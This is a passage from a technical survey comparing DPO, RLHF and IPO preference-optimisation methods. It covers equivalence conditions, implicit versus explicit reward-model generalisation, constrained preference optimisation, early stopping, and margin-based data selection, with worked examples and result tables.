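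The theorem requires reward-model training that searches for a sparse solution, which ordinary training doesn't do. The error bound for this estimator also shrinks more slowly as n grows, so with these values of d and k it no longer shows a difference between the methods beyond about 1.1 million labels. A more exact estimator keeps the advantage at any n but takes too much computation to be practical.

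Shi and colleagues tested this with a GPT-2 model of 774 million parameters, using another network as the true reward. They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. As the theory predicts, RLHF did better with the weak policy and online DPO did better with the weak reward model. In tests with 1,000 to 9,000 labels, explicit reward models also needed less data than DPO's implicit ones. This second result supports the practical conclusion but doesn't show that sparsity is the reason.

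### A reference policy that favours the rejected answer

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, propose a further condition. They argue that DPO and RLHF have the same objective only if the best policy under RLHF favours the chosen answer in every pair. If Δr is the true reward difference between the chosen and rejected answers, this requires

log(π_ref(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) > −Δr/β.

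The inequality fails when the reference policy favours the rejected answer too strongly. Yang and colleagues conclude that RLHF and DPO then optimise for different goals, and that DPO only improves on the reference policy while the trained policy still favours the rejected answer.

The inequality correctly describes when the best policy favours the chosen answer, but it isn't a condition for equivalence. DPO's derivation replaces the reward difference with β times the change in the log-odds between the two answers, and this identity holds whichever answer the policy favours. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this in an appendix and base their argument on the two objectives instead.

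An example with one prompt and two answers shows that the objectives still agree. Suppose β = 1, the reference policy gives the better answer 1% of the time, and 73% of people prefer that answer, so Δr = 1. The better answer's log-odds under the reference policy are −4.6, well below −1, so the inequality fails.

| Probability of the better answer | RLHF objective | DPO loss, all labels | DPO loss, majority labels only |
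|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (reference) | 0.010 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 2.7% | 0.017 | 0.582 | 0.313 |
| 50% | −1.114 | 1.246 | 0.010 |

The same policy is optimal under both RLHF and DPO. It gives the better answer 2.7% of the time and the worse answer 97.3% of the time, because a larger change would add more penalty than reward. DPO seems to have a different objective only in the last column, which leaves out the 27% of labels that favour the worse answer.

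The proof that the inequality is necessary has the same omission. Yang and colleagues start from RLHF's best policy, raise the odds of the chosen answer and calculate that the DPO loss falls, but they count only the labels that favour the chosen answer. They also never use the assumption that the inequality fails, so the same steps would wrongly imply that DPO differs from RLHF even for a reference policy that satisfies the inequality. When the opposite labels are included in their true proportion, RLHF's best policy minimises the DPO loss, so the argument fails.

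Real datasets usually have only one label per pair, and the loss on such a pair keeps falling as the margin grows, whether or not the reference policy gives the chosen answer the higher probability. The loss of an explicit reward model trained on the same labels behaves the same way. Yang and colleagues compare DPO trained on recorded labels with RLHF that is given the true reward, an advantage RLHF wouldn't have in practice.

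Their claim about gradients is sounder. Chen and colleagues proved that a pair the reference policy ranks badly needs a large margin before the trained policy makes the chosen answer more likely than the rejected one. The pair's weight in the gradient falls as that margin grows. With β = 0.1 and log-odds of −47 for the chosen answer under the reference policy, the weight has dropped to 0.009 by the time the order changes. Training can easily end before then, with a low loss and the rejected answer still more likely, although the objective often doesn't require the order to change.

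Such pairs are common. Yang and colleagues found that the inequality failed for 45.5% of preference pairs with Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the reference and β = 0.1. The log-odds had a standard deviation of about 47, while Δr/β averaged only 0.20. Under Bradley–Terry, that average would mean that people prefer the chosen answer 50.5% of the time, so the rewards were probably on a different scale. With a more plausible Δr of 2, the inequality would still fail for around 30% of pairs if the log-odds are roughly normally distributed. A developer who wants the model to favour the chosen answers therefore has reason to check those answers' probabilities directly, after DPO or RLHF, and perhaps to lower β.

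### Constrained preference optimisation

To make the policy favour the chosen answers, Yang and colleagues add a bonus to the RLHF objective. The bonus is γ times the average log-odds of the chosen answer against the rejected one. After an approximation, this leads to a loss they call constrained preference optimisation (CPO):

−log σ(m − g), where g = γ · (1/π_ref(y_w|x) + 1/π_ref(y_l|x)).

The best margin is Δr + g instead of Δr when the preference probabilities are exact and the policy is unrestricted. By design, CPO exaggerates people's preferences, most of all for answers to which the reference policy assigns low probability. If γ is large enough, every chosen answer becomes more likely than its rejected counterpart.

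The formula can't work as written with the probabilities of whole answers. An answer of 100 tokens with an average token probability of 0.5 has a probability of about 10^(−30), so at the paper's γ of 0.25 the added margin would exceed 10^29. Every pair would keep a weight of 1 throughout training, much as in the unlikelihood training that produced meaningless text for Rafailov and colleagues. A usable version has to rescale g. The paper also describes a simpler form with a constant margin.

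CPO had a length-corrected win rate of 26.6% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 25.1% for DPO. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, CPO scored 32.6% and DPO 28.9%. The difference was larger when the researchers made the reference policy worse by fine-tuning it on rejected answers from 20% to 40% of the data. CPO then scored between 24% and 28% on AlpacaEval, and DPO between 15% and 17%. DPO clearly depends on a good reference policy, but the experiment included no RLHF run, and RLHF's penalty would also hold a policy near the same bad reference.

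Another of their experiments casts doubt on the explanation for CPO's success. They trained a version of DPO that replaces the reference policy's log-odds with zero whenever they are negative. This removes the problem that CPO is supposed to solve, yet the model scored only 23.9%, compared with 34.0% for CPO with the same judge. CPO's benefit must therefore come largely from something else, perhaps just from training for a larger margin. Hong and colleagues also found that a constant margin improved DPO considerably.

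Yang and colleagues also derive a stricter loss, which sets a minimum for the log-odds of each chosen answer, but they haven't yet tested it in experiments.

### Training that stops early

The remaining condition is exact optimisation. Kong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Common Learning Constraints Alter Interpretations of Direct Preference Optimization*, argue that ordinary training constraints can undermine the link between DPO and RLHF with an optimal reward. *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) lists several of these constraints, including limited model capacity, early stopping, weight decay and limited numerical precision. If developers train for one pass over the data at a fixed learning rate, the policy class is in effect the set of policies that training can reach in that pass.

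Kong and colleagues respond by rederiving the DPO loss as an estimation problem with Gaussian noise, so that its justification no longer depends on unconstrained optimisation. This derivation assumes that binary preference labels are Gaussian, which *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* acknowledges nobody really believes.

Early stopping can matter even if the policy can express any distribution. In the skewed dataset, answers A, B and C have rewards 1, 2 and 0. If the policy can adjust each answer's score separately, DPO finds the correct policy when it runs to the end. But its first step raises A's score by 10.4 units, raises B's by 3.1 and lowers C's by 13.5, because A wins most of the 50 comparisons with C. A developer who stops soon afterwards gets a policy that favours A over B. The first step of reinforcement learning with the true reward leaves A's score unchanged and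 raises B's by as much as it lowers C's.

A reward model trained for only one step would also rank A above B. But in two-stage RLHF, developers can train the reward model until it fits the preference data, and still stop training the policy while it is close to the reference. With DPO, stopping early to limit the change in the policy also leaves the reward underfitted.

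## How well the implicit reward judges new answers

A DPO-trained policy can also score answers that people or other models wrote, because the implicit reward of any text can be computed from the policy and the reference policy. Faults of the pairwise loss, such as unknown reward levels and a poor fit to cyclic preferences, affect both implicit and explicit rewards. But the implicit reward is computed from the probabilities of an answer's tokens, and this affects which new answers it ranks correctly.

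Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, compared the accuracy of implicit and explicit reward models with 2 and 7 billion parameters. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the chosen answer gets the higher reward. The explicit model was more accurate in 52% of the comparisons on held-out pairs from the training dataset, and in more than 90% on other datasets. On those other datasets, the implicit rewards were 3% less accurate on average and 7% at worst. The explicit models trained for one pass over the data and the DPO models for two passes at a fifth of the learning rate, which may account for part of the gap.

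In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) removed this difference by giving both kinds of reward model the same starting network, preference pairs, loss and training schedule. They changed only how the models computed the reward. The explicit model applies a linear layer to the network's hidden embedding of the prompt and answer, while the implicit one uses the usual log-ratio of probabilities.

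### How an update spreads to other answers

To keep the mathematics manageable, Razin and colleagues hold the hidden embeddings fixed, so that training changes only the final layer. After one small update on a pair (x, y_w, y_l), the explicit reward of some other answer ȳ to a prompt x̄ changes by

η · σ(−d) · ⟨h(x̄, ȳ), h(x, y_w) − h(x, y_l)⟩.

Here η is the learning rate, d is the current reward difference, h is the hidden embedding of a prompt together with an answer, and angle brackets denote an inner product. The words of ȳ matter only through its embedding. Language models tend to give similar embeddings to texts with similar meanings, so the update also raises the reward of answers that mean the same as the chosen one, even if they share no words with it.

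The implicit reward depends on the tokens themselves. Suppose a question has four possible one-token answers, and the label prefers "Yes" to "No". With fixed embeddings, the update raises the score of "Yes" by, say, one unit, lowers the score of "No" by one unit and leaves the other two unchanged. Because probabilities must add to 1, every log-probability also shifts down by 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 units. For the explicit model, suppose the embedding is a single number for how strongly the answer agrees: 1 for "Yes", 0.9 for "Certainly", −1 for "No" and −0.8 for "Nope". The table omits the learning rate and other constants, so only the pattern within each column matters.

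| Answer | Starting probability | Change in explicit reward | Change in implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" (chosen) | 0.4 | +2.0 | +0.8 |
| "Certainly" | 0.3 | +1.8 | −0.2 |
| "No" (rejected) | 0.2 | −2.0 | −1.2 |
| "Nope" | 0.1 | −1.6 | −0.2 |

The implicit reward of "Certainly" falls by exactly as much as that of "Nope", even though "Certainly" means the same as the chosen answer. Razin and colleagues prove that this continues however long training lasts. If the training answers are single tokens and the embeddings stay fixed, the implicit reward has an accuracy of exactly 50% on pairs of tokens that never appeared in training, because it gives both tokens the same reward. An explicit reward model can rank such pairs correctly if the direction in embedding space that best separates the training answers also separates the new ones.

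For longer answers, the change in implicit reward is a sum over all pairs of one token from the new answer and one from a training answer. If a token matches one in the chosen answer and the two contexts have similar embeddings, the pair raises the new answer's reward. If the tokens differ, the pair can lower it, especially when each token would have been likely in the other's place, as is often true of synonyms.

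Assuming fixed embeddings overstates the problem. In real training the embeddings move too, which changes the scores of tokens that the data never mentions. In the single-token experiments on likelihood displacement, for example, training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" moved probability to "yes" and other spellings. An update can therefore change a synonym's score, but the loss doesn't ensure that it will, or that the change will be in the right direction.

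### A test with paraphrases

Razin and colleagues tested the prediction by training all of each model's weights. Their prompts asked a model whether it agreed with a statement. They wrote four chosen answers that agreed, such as "A truthful reply is yes", and four rejected answers that disagreed, such as "My judgement: no". After training on 80 prompts, both kinds of reward model ranked these answers perfectly on those prompts and on 40 new ones.

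The researchers then swapped in paraphrases, such as "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope". The explicit models still ranked every pair correctly. The implicit models ranked 2.2% of pairs correctly for the training prompts and 1.9% for the new ones, averaged over four language models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters.

An accuracy of 2% is far worse than guessing, so the implicit models had learned a misleading cue, which the wording suggests was the opening word. Both paraphrases of the chosen answers begin with "My", as do two of the four original rejected answers, so training had probably made that opening less likely. The paraphrases of the rejected answers begin with "I", which opens none of the original answers. The theory describes this kind of token cue, so the 2% figure is good evidence for the mechanism. However, it is a poor estimate of how implicit rewards handle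 paraphrases in general, because other paraphrases might have given a much less extreme result.

### Tests on chat and maths data

In a more realistic experiment, Razin and colleagues trained reward models based on six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained on either 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, which is mostly general chat, or 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH, which pairs correct with incorrect solutions to maths problems. They used GPT-4.1 to paraphrase and translate the UltraFeedback test answers, and took further test pairs from RewardBench, a standard benchmark for reward models. Both kinds of model ranked more than 99% of their training pairs correctly, so a better fit to the training data doesn't explain differences on the test sets. The table gives average accuracy.

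| Test pairs | Trained on chat: explicit | Trained on chat: implicit | Trained on maths: explicit | Trained on maths: implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 75.2% | 64.6% | 48.7% | 47.5% |
| UltraFeedback, paraphrased | 68.7% | 57.9% | 46.7% | 43.3% |
| UltraFeedback, in French | 64.5% | 61.6% | 48.4% | 47.5% |
| UltraFeedback, in Spanish | 66.2% | 61.2% | 48.5% | 46.2% |
| RewardMATH | 59.4% | 59.3% | 97.1% | 97.2% |
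| RewardBench, maths | 51.3% | 73.7% | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardBench, code | 75.4% | 83.0% | 60.4% | 74.0% |

The contrast was starkest when the models were trained on RewardMATH and tested on RewardBench's maths pairs. The explicit models ranked these pairs almost perfectly, while the implicit models were close to chance. Such small models are unlikely to have learned to check mathematics this well from 1,000 pairs. The explicit models may instead have relied on some property of the answers, such as how the solutions are set out, that separates right from wrong in both datasets even when the wording changes.

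The chat results fit the token-cue account less well. The implicit models were already 10.6 points behind on ordinary UltraFeedback pairs, which Razin and colleagues attribute to even these test answers putting familiar kinds of content in new words. Both kinds of model then lost between 6 and 7 points on paraphrased answers, a larger share of the implicit models' lead over guessing because that lead was smaller. But when the answers were translated into French, which replaces nearly every token, the explicit models lost 10.7 points and the implicit ones only 3.0. If shared tokens fully explained the results, translation should have hurt the implicit models most.

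Implicit reward models also did better than explicit ones on some unfamiliar subjects. After training on chat, they were 22 points more accurate on RewardBench's maths pairs and 8 points more accurate on its code pairs. After training on maths, they were 14 points more accurate on code. Razin and colleagues leave the cause to future research. A developer therefore can't assume that an explicit model will judge better outside the subject of its training data.

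Experiments with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct also tested two other differences between the methods. The implicit reward depends on the embeddings at every point in an answer, while the explicit reward uses only the last one. Averaging the embeddings over the whole answer in the explicit model didn't close the gap, and neither did removing the reference policy from the implicit reward.

A third type of reward model takes the prompt, the answer and a question about whether the answer is correct, and its reward is the probability of the token "Yes". After training on chat, these models scored 71.4% on UltraFeedback and 66.7% on the paraphrases, well above the implicit models. So a reward based on token probabilities can still work when the wording changes. The weakness appears when the reward uses the probabilities of the answer's own tokens.

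### Whether a judge that must also write has a harder task

Another explanation for the gap is that an implicit reward model apparently has to learn to produce correct answers as well as check them, because raising their reward means making them more likely relative to the reference. An explicit model only has to check answers, which for many problems is much easier than finding them.

Razin and colleagues prove that judging with an implicit reward doesn't require this. A policy can give every correct answer a reward at least δ higher than every wrong one even if

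π(correct | x) ≤ π_ref(correct | x) · exp(δ/β),

where "correct" stands for all the correct answers to the prompt together. With δ = 1 and β = 0.1, the factor is about 22,000. If the reference policy finds a correct answer once in a trillion attempts, such a policy finds one at most once in about 45 million, yet it ranks every correct answer above every wrong one. This works because the implicit reward measures a change in probability, and a tiny probability can grow a great deal and remain tiny.

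The proof constructs a suitable policy but doesn't show that training would find it. To test this, the researchers trained Pythia-1B, a model with a billion parameters, to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are round trips through a network that follow existing links and visit each point once. Finding one is an NP-complete problem, so a fast general method is unlikely to exist, but checking a proposed route only requires looking up its links. Each prompt described a network of ten points. The chosen answer was an order of points that formed a Hamiltonian cycle, and the rejected answer was one that didn't.

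| | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on 1,000 training pairs | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy on 200 test pairs | 98.0% | 99.3% |
| Correct cycles written | not applicable | 0 |

The implicit models were slightly better judges than the explicit ones, although they didn't write a single correct cycle when the researchers sampled one answer per prompt. That result is weaker evidence of inability than it looks, because if a network has only one correct cycle, just 20 of the 3.6 million possible orders trace it. A model several times better than chance would probably also have found none in 1,200 attempts. Still, the models judged answers almost perfectly but had no useful ability to solve the problem.

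Hamiltonian cycles may be unusually easy for an implicit reward to judge. A wrong route includes a link that the graph lacks, and the policy can lower the probability of the token where that link appears. In other tasks, such as the one in Shi and colleagues' two-token theorem, the value of an early token depends on how the answer is likely to continue. The cycle experiment shows that judging doesn't always require the ability to generate, but it doesn't rule out that an implicit reward needs more data in such tasks. It also leaves open whether the difference between finding and checking answers makes DPO models write worse answers than RLHF models.

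### A benchmark of different preferences

In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) tested 24 reward models on a different skill, adapting to what a particular user wants. For each of 1,097 tasks, language models wrote four answers in different styles, then four prompts that each made one of the answers the most suitable. A good reward model therefore has to change which answer it scores highest when the prompt changes. For example, a short formal answer suits a request for a precise legal definition of armed robbery, while a chatty one suits a safety workshop for teenagers.

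The benchmark includes an explicit reward model and a DPO policy from Tulu 3, an openly documented model family. Both are built on Llama 3.1 8B.

| Model | Pairs ranked correctly | Best of four answers identified |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% | 25% |
| Tulu 3 8B, DPO | 55.4% | 31.1% |
| Tulu 3 8B, explicit reward model | 62.7% | 39.3% |
| Best 8B explicit model (Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3) | 70.0% | 49.2% |

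The two Tulu models differ in their training data as well as in how they compute a reward, so the 7-point gap can't be attributed to the implicit reward alone. Length may also contribute, because the implicit reward in this test is a plain sum over tokens and the answers vary in length by design, averaging about 530 tokens in the tersest style and about 1,120 in the most verbose. RMGAP paraphrases the prompts rather than the answers, so it doesn't test the token-cue account directly. It does show that DPO policies still judge answers poorly on a current benchmark, and that even good explicit reward models fail to pick the best answer about half the time.

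### Using the implicit reward to label and score answers

The implicit reward is attractive because it requires no training beyond DPO itself. It can be used to label new pairs for further training. Lin and colleagues trained Gemma-2B with DPO, had it write new answers, labelled them with either an explicit or an implicit reward model, and trained it again. After two such rounds, the length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 on the AlpacaEval benchmark had risen from 10.1% to 13.9% with explicit labels and to 11.1% with implicit ones, so explicit labels gave nearly four times the gain. Each round changes both the prompts and the model's answers, so the reward model must score text unlike its training data.

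Developers can also use the implicit reward to find the faulty step in a piece of reasoning. The implicit reward of an answer is a sum of one term per token, so adding up the terms in a step gives a score for that step. But the DPO loss depends only on the totals for whole answers. If a wrong solution has a total of −2, the loss is the same whether the whole penalty falls on the faulty step or four steps have −0.5 each.

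Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, measured the consequences on maths problems. In the first test, each reward model picked the best of 4, 16 or 64 solutions from the model whose answers it was trained on. The second test was ProcessBench, where the reward model has to locate errors in solutions written in an unfamiliar format.

| Starting model | Correct picks: explicit | Correct picks: DPO | Error-finding score: explicit | Error-finding score: DPO | Error-finding score: retrained log-ratio |
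|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 27.1% | 26.3% | 38.2 | 27.8 | 39.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8.3% | 7.7% | 27.3 | 27.5 | 34.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 19.7% | 19.9% | 37.7 | 31.9 | 38.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.3% | 46.7% | 45.3 | 42.4 | 45.6 |

The DPO reward was within a point of the explicit model at picking whole solutions in a familiar format, but it was clearly worse at finding errors with three of the four starting models. The last column shows Gao and colleagues' remedy, which keeps the log-ratio but trains it differently. At every point in a solution, they train the average log-ratio of the tokens so far to predict whether the final answer will be correct. This made the log-ratio at least as good as the explicit model at finding errors. The log-ratio can therefore be used to judge steps well, but DPO's loss doesn't train it for that.

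The same difference also appeared in reinforcement learning. When Gao and colleagues added the DPO reward to an automatic check of the final answer, average maths scores changed by −1.0 to +0.8 points compared with the check alone. When they added the retrained log-ratio instead, average scores rose for all four models, by up to 2.8 points.

### Choosing training pairs by their margin

Developers can also use the implicit reward to select preference data. In *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) use an existing DPO model to compute the margin m of every pair in a dataset, then keep the 10% with the smallest margins. They argue that these pairs are the most instructive because a pair's weight in the gradient, σ(−m), grows as its margin shrinks.

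This argument has a gap, because the margins come from one model and the selected pairs train another. In DPO, every pair has the same weight when the new policy starts training. The method can work only if pairs that are hard for the old model are also useful for training the new one.

The results are still encouraging for DPO. The table compares the selected 10% with the full dataset and a random 10%. The reward-model columns give accuracy on RewardBench, and the DPO columns give length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0.

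| Dataset | Reward model: selected | Reward model: full | Reward model: random | DPO: selected | DPO: full | DPO: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 70.6% | 70.1% | 68.8% | 17.9% | 17.8% | 16.6% |
| Skywork | 75.9% | 78.1% | 71.9% | 20.6% | 18.1% | 19.6% |
| UltraFeedback | 73.3% | 73.9% | 70.2% | 18.4% | 18.4% | 17.5% |
| RLHFlow | 75.2% | 75.6% | 73.9% | 19.9% | 18.7% | 18.6% |

Selected data beat randomly chosen data in every comparison. With DPO, the selected data matched or beat the full dataset, although it beat a random tenth by only about one point. With explicit reward models, it beat the full dataset only on SHP, a collection of human preferences.

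Other research recommends the opposite. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) reports that pairs with small reward margins make poor training data for DPO. It recommends a clear gap between the two answers, but not the widest possible one. Taking a rejected answer two standard deviations below the average reward worked better than taking the worst of 200. *Reveal the Mystery of DPO* (2025) argues on theoretical grounds that DPO converges faster on pairs with large and consistent gaps in both reward and policy probability. *Olmo 3* also finds that more contrast between the answers helps.

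The two recommendations can be compatible because they concern different margins. When two answers are close in true quality, the label is nearly random. A small implicit margin means only that the DPO model's implicit reward doesn't strongly favour the labelled answer, perhaps because the better answer is worded in an unfamiliar way. The most useful pairs may be those where one answer is clearly better but the existing model's implicit reward doesn't reflect the difference.

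Qi and colleagues' method ranks pairs by their signed margin, so it first keeps those where the DPO model most strongly prefers the rejected answer. Some of these pairs are hard cases with correct labels and others have flipped labels, and the method can't distinguish them. In their gradient argument, Qi and colleagues set negative margins aside as undesirable, but their selection rule favours them. Implicit rewards misjudge many new answers, so the margin alone is weak evidence of whether a label is correct. A developer who selects pairs this way has good reason to check the labels with an explicit reward model or a human judge before training.

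## Why one-sided labels push the reward to infinity, and the IPO loss

The margins discussed in the previous section would have kept growing if training had continued. Most preference pairs have a single label, so every label favours the same answer. The loss for such a pair, −log σ(m), gets closer to zero as the margin m grows but never reaches it, so the best-fitting margin is infinite.

If a pair had labels in both directions, the fitted margin would be finite, such as log 4 when 80% of them favour one answer. But as Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) point out in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, a true preference of 80% can look like 100% in a small sample. A single label is always unanimous. With a true preference of 80%, three labels all agree 52% of the time, and ten labels 11% of the time. Extra labels help only if the judges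 sometimes disagree, so repeated labels from a language model that always gives the same verdict on a pair don't help.

### What happens to β

Let h = m/β be the amount by which training has shifted the log-odds of the chosen answer against the rejected one, relative to the reference policy. A larger β makes this shift smaller when the best margin is finite. If the best margin is infinite, the shift is infinite for any β, and the best policy never gives the rejected answer. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty gets weaker as preferences get closer to certainty.

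In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) consider a dataset in which no answer appears in more than one pair and a policy that can adjust each answer separately. The loss reaches its lowest value whenever every rejected answer has zero probability and every chosen answer has any probability above zero. Nearly all the probability can therefore go to answers that don't appear in the data. They add that β can slow this process but can't prevent it.

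The slowing can be considerable. Suppose the reference policy gives each of two answers half the time, and training has raised the probability of the chosen answer to 99%. The table shows how much weight the pair then has in the gradient.

| β | Margin m at 99% | Remaining weight, σ(−m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| 1 | 4.6 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 46 | about 10⁻²⁰ |

At β = 10, plain gradient descent would in practice never reach 99%. So β still matters in real training runs, but its effect depends on the optimiser, the learning rate and the number of steps.

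Real networks also can't adjust each answer separately. If a network treats 100 similar pairs alike, and 80 labels favour one kind of answer while 20 favour the other, the best shared margin is log 4, even though each pair has only one label. Fisch and colleagues reply that language models have far more weights than preference datasets have pairs, so they can eventually fit each pair on its own. How closely a model does so depends on how long it trains.

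### The protection of an underfitted reward model

An explicit reward model trained on the same labels also fits them best with an infinite reward difference. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues observe that in practice reward models stay well short of this, partly because developers regularise them, as Christiano and colleagues did. The second stage of RLHF then starts from a finite reward difference, and β works as intended. If the reward model learns a difference of 3, the best policy multiplies the odds of the better answer by 20 at β = 1 and by only 1.35 at β = 10.

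DPO has no separate stage in which to underfit the reward. Its policy would be just as safe if its margin also stopped at 3, but the developer would have to stop training the policy at the right moment. The protection in two-stage RLHF comes from how people train reward models, and training a reward model to the limit would remove it. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues don't measure the underfitting, so their explanation is plausible but not established.

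### What early stopping can do

Stopping training early keeps every margin finite, and held-out labels can help decide when to stop. If 80% of people prefer the chosen answers in a group of similar pairs, the average loss on new labels is 0.69 at m = 0, 0.50 at m = log 4 and 1.01 at m = 5, so an overconfident policy at m = 5 does worse than an untrained one at m = 0.

The test measures only the policy's margins on existing answers. Barla, Nevali and colleagues consider it unreliable for choosing when to stop, because that choice should depend on the quality of the answers the model writes (*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, 2026). A policy can have sensible margins while both answers in each pair lose probability to other outputs (see the section on undetermined rewards).

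Early stopping also ends training on all pairs at once. Fisch and colleagues show the resulting conflict with a toy policy that picks each word of an answer independently. Its vocabulary is "yes", "no", "it" and "is", all equally likely at first. The preferred answer is "yes it is" and the rejected answer is "no it is". DPO raises the score of "yes", lowers the score of "no" by the same amount and doesn't change the scores of the other two words. The table shows the probabilities after the score of "yes" has risen by 2 and the score of "no" has fallen by 2.

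| Answer | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| "yes it is" (chosen) | 1.6% | 0.9% |
| "no it is" (rejected) | 1.6% | 0.02% |
| "yes yes yes" | 1.6% | 47% |

In this model, the chosen answer loses probability fastest when the two answers are nearly the same. A developer who stops training early enough to protect such pairs will underfit pairs whose answers differ more. A real language model conditions on the preceding words, so it wouldn't repeat "yes" this readily, but training still has to stop at the same point for every pair.

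### A general objective

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues look for an objective whose best policy stays near the reference even when all the labels agree. They start from a general objective called ΨPO. For each prompt, the policy should maximise

E_{y∼π, y′∼μ}[Ψ(P(y ≻ y′ | x))] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here μ is the distribution that the compared answers came from, and Ψ is any non-decreasing function. The objective compares the policy's answers with answers from μ, converts each preference probability into a score with Ψ, and subtracts the usual penalty.

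If Ψ is the log-odds, Ψ(q) = log(q/(1−q)), and people's preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, then Ψ(P(y ≻ y′)) is r(y) − r(y′). Averaging over y′ gives r(y) minus a constant, so the best policy is the one that RLHF and DPO look for. This choice of Ψ heavily rewards near-certain preferences. Raising a preference from 50% to 60% adds 0.41 to Ψ, while raising it from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.31, and Ψ is infinite at 100%.

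Identity preference optimisation (IPO) uses the identity function instead, Ψ(q) = q. The same two improvements are worth 0.1 and 0.009. An answer's reward is its average win rate against answers from μ, so it always lies between 0 and 1. Because the reward is bounded, the KL penalty still constrains the policy.

For example, suppose μ gives two answers equally often and a share p of people prefer the first. Half of the time, the first answer is compared with itself, which counts as a 50% win. Its average win rate is therefore 0.25 + p/2, and the other answer's is 0.25 + (1 − p)/2. The difference is p − 0.5, so h is (p − 0.5)/β for IPO's best policy and log(p/(1−p))/β for DPO's.

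The last three columns give the better answer's probability under the best policy, starting from 50%.

| Share preferring it | DPO's target for m | IPO's target for m | DPO, β = 1 | IPO, β = 1 | IPO, β = 0.216 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.10 | 60% | 52% | 61% |
| 80% | 1.39 | 0.30 | 80% | 57% | 80% |
| 99% | 4.60 | 0.49 | 99% | 62% | 91% |
| 100% | infinite | 0.50 | 100% | 62% | 91% |

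At the same β, IPO changes the policy much less than DPO, but rescaling β removes much of the difference. In the last column, I chose β so that the two methods agree at 80%. They then nearly agree at 60% too, and differ only when people are close to unanimous.

### From win rates to a squared loss

A developer could estimate each answer's win rate and then run reinforcement learning, but IPO reaches the same policy with a single loss. As in DPO's derivation, the formula for the best policy gives a condition on every pair of answers:

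h(y, y′) = [P(y ≻ μ) − P(y′ ≻ μ)]/β,

where P(y ≻ μ) is y's average win rate. One way to meet the condition is to minimise the average squared difference between the two sides. Nobody knows the win rates, however, and a dataset records only whether y beat y′ in one comparison.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that the recorded result can replace the difference in win rates. Let I be 1 if y won and 0 if it lost. Then the average of (h(y, y′) − I/β)² differs from the original squared error only by a constant. The two targets differ for any particular pair, but the discrepancies cancel in the average because h is a term for y minus a term for y′, and both answers are drawn independently from μ.

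Each record can count in both orders. In one order, the chosen answer comes first and the target for h is 1/β. In the other, the rejected answer comes first, I is 0 and the target is 0. Averaging the two squared errors gives

½·(h − 1/β)² + ½·h² = (h − 1/(2β))² + 1/(4β²),

where h is now the shift towards the chosen answer. The last term doesn't depend on the policy, so the IPO loss is

L_IPO = E_{(x, y_w, y_l)∼D} [(h − 1/(2β))²].

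Every label therefore has the same target, h = 1/(2β), or m = ½. Above this target, the gradient changes sign and training reduces the margin. If 80% of labels favour one answer and 20% the other, the targets average 0.8·½ − 0.2·½ = 0.3, as in the table. Label smoothing, which the next section explains, also gives a finite target but keeps the logistic loss.

### What IPO gives up

DPO recovers the Bradley–Terry reward, up to a constant for each prompt, if people follow that model and there are enough labels. IPO doesn't, because it relies on win rates, which also depend on the answers being compared against. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) writes IPO's best policy as a function of the preferences, the reference policy and the sampling distribution μ. Suppose answers A, B and C have true rewards 0, 1 and 2. If μ gives each answer a third of the time, the win rates of neighbouring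 answers differ by 0.20. If μ gives A 80% of the time and B and C 10% each, the difference is 0.22 between A and B but 0.17 between B and C. DPO's reward differences between neighbouring answers would be 1 in both cases.

The proof also requires the two answers in a pair to be independent draws from the same distribution. Datasets that deliberately match a strong answer with a weak one don't meet this condition. Like DPO, IPO doesn't determine the probability of answers that nobody compared.

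The most visible drawback of IPO is its uniform target. Rho (2025), in *Margin Adaptive DPO*, notes that IPO strengthens the signal from pairs with a subtle difference and weakens it for pairs with an obvious one, but objects that a single target can't adapt to the size of each pair's difference. The objection is fair for a model that fits every pair separately, although DPO then also has the same infinite target for every pair. A model that generalises across similar pairs can learn smaller margins for contested pairs under either loss, but under IPO with two equally sampled answers, the target margin can't exceed ½ even when the preference is unanimous.

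A limit of ½ may be too low when the reference policy strongly favours bad answers. Suppose everyone prefers a safe answer to a dangerous one, but the reference policy gives the dangerous one 10,000 times as often. At β = 0.1, IPO's target is h = 5, which multiplies the safe answer's odds by 148 and leaves the dangerous answer 67 times as common. Lowering β to 0.054 would make the two equally likely, but it would also require the same large shift for every pair in the dataset where the preferred answer is only trivially better.

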